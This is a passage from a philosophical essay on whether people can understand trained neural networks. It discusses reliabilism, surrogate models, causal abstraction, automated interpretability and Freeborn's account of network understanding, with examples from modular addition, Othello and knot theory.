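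Durán treats random errors separately. If a serious error recurs when people rerun the algorithm under similar conditions, it is probably systematic, and otherwise it may have been due to chance. This test is less useful for trained networks because a network with fixed parameters will usually give the same answer to the same input, so nearly all of its errors would count as systematic. The test mainly detects problems like hardware faults.

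The examples also suggest that reliabilism requires some transparency. To correct the error about the pets, someone had to find out which records the system was using. Knowing this is much less than knowing how the system works inside, but more than knowing its success rate.

Sullivan adds that people need more evidence when more is at stake. Established medical knowledge supports the use of a network that distinguishes melanomas from harmless moles, since doctors already judge moles by their appearance. No such knowledge supports the claim that a network can detect sexual orientation from faces, and people have used similar claims to justify racism and eugenics. The two networks are about equally opaque, so opacity does not explain why the second needs so much more evidence.

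Computational reliabilism is a convincing account of trust, at least where people can test a system often and the conditions of use stay the same. But it does not refute premise 1. Someone who trusts a reliable oracle knows what will happen but not how the oracle works. If reliabilists are right, many users of a network do not need a reconstruction of it, though those who want to know how it works still do.

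### Simplified surrogates

Scientists rarely accept the choice that premises 3 and 4 seem to present, between a copy that is too large to read and a small model that leaves out the mechanism. They simplify and hope to keep what matters.

Páez (2024), in *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, examines surrogates, which are very simple models that stand in for opaque ones, such as a short list of rules or a small decision tree. He compares them with the toy models of science, like Schelling's model of neighbourhood segregation, but a surrogate represents another model rather than something in the world. Páez hopes that surrogates will help ordinary users make informed decisions or change what they can. He notes that surrogates work only when the inputs mean something to people, such as income rather than the brightness of a single pixel.

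A surrogate can match a model on every actual case and still be wrong about what would happen if a case changed. Suppose a bank's network refuses loans to everyone in one postcode. By coincidence, all the applicants from that postcode earn less than £30,000 and all the others earn more. The surrogate "refuse anyone who earns less than £30,000" agrees with the network on every applicant. But a refused applicant who raised their income above £30,000 would be refused again, because the network decides by postcode.

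Sullivan notes that people deliberately build the answers to what-if questions into a traditional model, whereas with a trained network they have to extract the answers afterwards and verify that they are faithful to how the network works. This would be easy for the bank, because someone could submit an imaginary application with a higher income and the same postcode and see that the network still refuses it. It is much harder with thousands of inputs, because nobody knows which combinations to try.

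A surrogate can be useful even if it is wrong in places. Chirimuuta discusses a method that researchers used for nearly three decades to read intended arm movements from the motor cortex. It assumes that each neuron has a preferred direction and fires most when the intended movement points that way. The method finds the intended direction by adding up one arrow per neuron, each pointing in the neuron's preferred direction with a length proportional to its firing rate.

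Suppose that four neurons prefer up, down, left and right, and that each fires at a rate of 10 + 10 cos(angle between the movement and its preferred direction). For a movement to the right, the rates are 10, 10, 0 and 20. The method adds up one arrow per neuron, which points in the neuron's preferred direction and is as long as its rate. The up and down arrows cancel, so the total correctly points right. With a second neuron that preferred up, the total would point about 27 degrees too high. The method therefore relies on preferred directions being spread evenly, and researchers now believe that they are not. But the brain adjusts to the error when people use the method to control a cursor or a robotic arm in real time.

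Newer decoders predict movements better, but it is harder to see why they work. Chirimuuta concludes that prediction and understanding trade off in this field, and that people can gain understanding from models that are not literally true. If so, a correct reconstruction may not even be necessary for understanding. The example is less reassuring for an auditor, because a simplification that is fine for moving a cursor could hide the one input in a million on which a network does something dangerous. People can only decide what to leave out of an account once they know what they want it for.

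### Causal abstraction

The loan surrogate failed because it matched only the network's outputs on actual applicants. Causal abstraction, which Atticus Geiger and colleagues applied to neural networks in 2021, also tests whether a model matches the network's intermediate steps. An analyst proposes a small model and says which units in the network correspond to each of its variables. The analyst then runs the network on one input, but replaces the activity of some of those units with their activity on a different input, and makes the corresponding replacement in the small model. If the small model is right, the two outputs should still agree.

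We can try this test on the exclusive-or network y = h₁ − 2h₂, which has both an arithmetical and a logical interpretation. In the arithmetical interpretation, h₁ is the number of inputs that are 1. In the logical one, it indicates only whether at least one input is 1, and the output means "at least one but not both". If we run the network on (1, 1), where h₁ = 2 and h₂ = 1, and replace h₁ with 1, its value for (1, 0), the output becomes 1 − 2 = −1, as the arithmetical interpretation predicts. The logical interpretation predicts 0, because "at least one" and "both" are still true. The test therefore favours the arithmetical interpretation, which no ordinary input could have done.

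However, which interpretation is right depends on whether we care about the exact value of y or only about the yes-or-no answer. If the user treats any y above zero as "yes" and anything else as "no", then −1 and 0 both mean "no", and the logical interpretation passes this test and every other test that replaces h₁ or h₂.

A causal abstraction is stricter than a match in behaviour and looser than a strong isomorphism. For example, the two-state parity machine is a causal abstraction of the modulo-4 counter. It has fewer states, but if someone moves the counter from state 1 to state 2, the smaller machine correctly predicts that the report will change from "odd" to "even". It doesn't show whether the larger machine counts to four or stores the last symbol. That difference doesn't affect the reports, so someone who only wants to know how the machine keeps track of parity doesn't need to know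 it.

Premise 4 is therefore true but easy to overstate. A small reconstruction always leaves some of the mechanism undetermined, but if it passes tests like these, the undetermined part may not matter for the question someone is asking. Freeborn similarly requires only a partial match that preserves the relations relevant to the property in question.

In 2025, Denis Sutter and colleagues proved a limit on these tests. If the translation between units and variables can be arbitrarily complicated, then under fairly mild assumptions any network can be matched to any algorithm. This is close to Newman's objection and has the same remedy, which is to require a translation simple enough to understand. But nothing ensures that a large network has both a small causal abstraction and a simple translation, and premise 3 still applies to any network that lacks either. Some transformers kept a separate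 estimate for each of five hidden processes, which is an encouraging sign that networks may factor into simpler parts more often than their size suggests, although researchers had built the data from five parts.

### Letting AI systems do the surveying

If a network is too large for people to survey, another AI system might survey it for them. In 2023, OpenAI researchers had the language model GPT-4 write a short explanation of what activates each of 307,200 neurons in an older model, GPT-2 XL. They scored each explanation by how well GPT-4 could use it to predict the neuron's activity. Just over 1,000 explanations, or about one in 300, scored at least 0.8, where 1 is a perfect prediction.

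Better models can presumably write better explanations. But even if all 307,200 explanations were perfect, someone who read one every ten seconds, eight hours a day, would need about 107 days to finish. They would then know what activates each neuron, but not how the neurons work together to produce an output. An AI system that surveys a network for people would have to find a short account of how the whole network works, if there is one, as well as label its parts.

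Evidence from 2026 suggests that size is becoming less of an obstacle for AI systems than for people. Axiom's agents took 24 days to rewrite the classification of finite simple groups, a proof that no single mathematician had fully absorbed. But they had Lean to detect wrong steps. Researchers who explain networks have no equivalent checker, and they often can't tell which of several explanations to accept. Levinson's 2026 search of Gemma-2-9B used an automatic method to split the model's activity into components, and ended with one weak candidate for a belief state. More automation would produce candidates faster, but someone or something would still have to choose between them.

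Causal abstraction could provide part of a checker. An AI analyst could propose a small model of a network, and an ordinary program could test it on millions of replacements, so nobody would have to trust the analyst. The tests would be weaker than a proof because they might miss the inputs that matter, but they would give people a reason to accept an explanation other than how convincing it sounds.

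Even if the explanation is right, the person who receives it may not understand the network. If the AI analyst finds a short account, like the one of the Clock, it can teach the account to people, who can then answer what-if questions by themselves. It does not matter then who found the account. If even the shortest account is too long for people to learn, they can only ask the analyst one question at a time. They would get correct answers but, like someone consulting de Regt and Dieks's oracle, would not understand why they are correct.

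Beisbart considers a scientist who uses the network itself to answer what-if questions, much as Teller thought people could survey a proof with a computer's help. Beisbart replies that, strictly speaking, it is the human and the computer together that understand, while people usually want to know what they understand on their own.

This is a reasonable way to draw the line, although people who rely on pencils and reference books can still understand what they are doing. The difference seems to be that readers take facts from a reference book but draw the inferences themselves. If the machine draws the inferences too, the person may not notice when an answer makes no sense, or know what to ask next.

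### Whether the network itself understands

Freeborn's account implies that some understanding may already exist inside the network. On this account, a system understands a property of its target if it meets four conditions. It must contain an adequate model of some aspect of the target. The model must track the property rather than merely memorise examples. Stable rules must connect the model to the target, such as the rule that a certain token stands for a certain square on a board. The system must also be able to use the model to derive roughly correct predictions. A system can meet these conditions to a greater or lesser degree, and none of them requires consciousness or language.

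Freeborn trained a small transformer on 60% of the 12,769 possible sums modulo 113. It soon answered nearly all of these correctly but failed on the other 40%, so at first it had mostly memorised the training sums. Much later in training, its accuracy on the other 40% rose sharply. Freeborn takes this as a change from memorisation to understanding, since the network now followed a rule that works for every pair of numbers.

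Earlier researchers had trained a transformer only on lists of Othello moves. A second network could identify the contents of each square of the board from the transformer's internal activity, with an error rate of about 2%. When the researchers changed this activity to represent a different board, the transformer's predicted moves changed to suit that board, even if that board could never occur in a real game. By Freeborn's conditions, the transformer understood the state of the board.

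In another example, it is hard to say what does the understanding. Freeborn trained a network with 4,481 parameters to reproduce a formula whose value is zero on the surface of a torus, the shape of a ring doughnut. The network learned from separate points, yet the surface defined by its outputs had exactly one hole. The network outputs only a number for each point, and a separate program constructed the surface and counted the holes. In one place Freeborn treats that program as part of the system that understands, and in another as the investigator's tool. If it is only a tool, the network contains the information that there is one hole but does not derive it, so it seems to fail the fourth condition.

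Freeborn thinks that networks' understanding is usually fractured, meaning that they rely on a patchwork of local rules instead of a few general principles. The variables a network uses often do not correspond to the natural variables of its subject. A small change to the input can switch the network from one rule to another, and some rules hold only in the training data. For example, researchers found in 2025 that language models did arithmetic with a collection of separate heuristics instead of a general method. Freeborn suggests that patchworks are common because training can find them easily and, once the loss is low, does little to replace them. In the modular addition network, training also penalised large weights, which pushed the network towards a simpler solution.

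The evidence for this hypothesis comes mostly from other people's studies, since Freeborn's own examples are largely successes. But if the hypothesis is right, it strengthens premise 3. A correct account of a patchwork is a long list of local rules, and no notation or AI analyst could reduce it to a few principles without getting some cases wrong. People would then have correctly learned that the network has no unified method, which is a kind of understanding, though probably not the kind they hoped for.

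Even if the network had an unfractured understanding, we would not automatically share it. The Clock network could add modulo 113 before anyone had worked out how it did so.

### What people can learn from deep learning

Beisbart's 2025 paper is about understanding the world, but it also clarifies what a reconstruction would have to contribute. He presents a network's prediction as the conclusion of an argument with two premises. The first is that the input is true, for instance that the temperature and pressure have certain values now. The second is that the target behaves as the network's function describes. In this form, the argument contains no recognisable law, cause or mechanism, so it does not explain the prediction. It might do so if someone could break the second premise down into laws, causes or mechanisms, but a scientist who has only trained and used the network can't do this.

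Researchers have sometimes reconstructed a model in terms they understand. In 2023, Lemos and colleagues trained a network on the orbits of bodies in the solar system and extracted Newton's law of gravitation from it. But Beisbart describes this as "explanation in, explanation out", because the researchers had designed the network around forces between pairs of bodies and had built in Newton's second and third laws.

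In a similar experiment, Freeborn trained two systems on Tycho Brahe's observations of Mars. One fitted curves to the planet's position in the sky, and none of its parameters described an orbit. The other was restricted to orbits that obey Kepler's laws, and it found an eccentricity of 0.096 and a period of 687.05 days, close to the modern values of 0.093 and 687 days. The second system is much easier to learn from, largely because Kepler had already done the hardest part, which was discovering those laws.

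Beisbart is more optimistic about what scientists can learn by running a model many times. In one study he discusses, Knüsel and Baumberger used a random forest, a model made of many decision trees, to predict global temperatures. The model reproduced the observed warming only when they included human influence on the climate. This supports the claim that people caused at least part of the warming, and nobody had to know how the model worked inside to draw that conclusion. The inference is safe only if the model correctly represents the relationship between the variables and no other cause changes at the same time. It also identifies a cause but not how that cause produces the effect.

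Mathematicians have used a network that nobody reconstructed to help prove a theorem about knots. Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, describes how they suspected a connection between the geometric and algebraic properties of knots. They trained a network to predict an algebraic property, the signature, from the geometric ones. It was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% by chance, so there was probably a connection. They then measured how strongly each geometric property affected the network's error, and three stood out. From these, the mathematicians defined a new quantity, the natural slope, and conjectured how it relates to the signature. Their first conjecture was false for some knots, but they corrected it and proved the theorem.

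Duede argues that the network's opacity did no harm, because the theorem depends on the proof, not the network. The mathematicians came to understand something new about knots while knowing very little about how the network made its predictions. A reconstruction might have led them to the theorem sooner, or it might have given them a long, accurate formula with no obvious connection to slopes.
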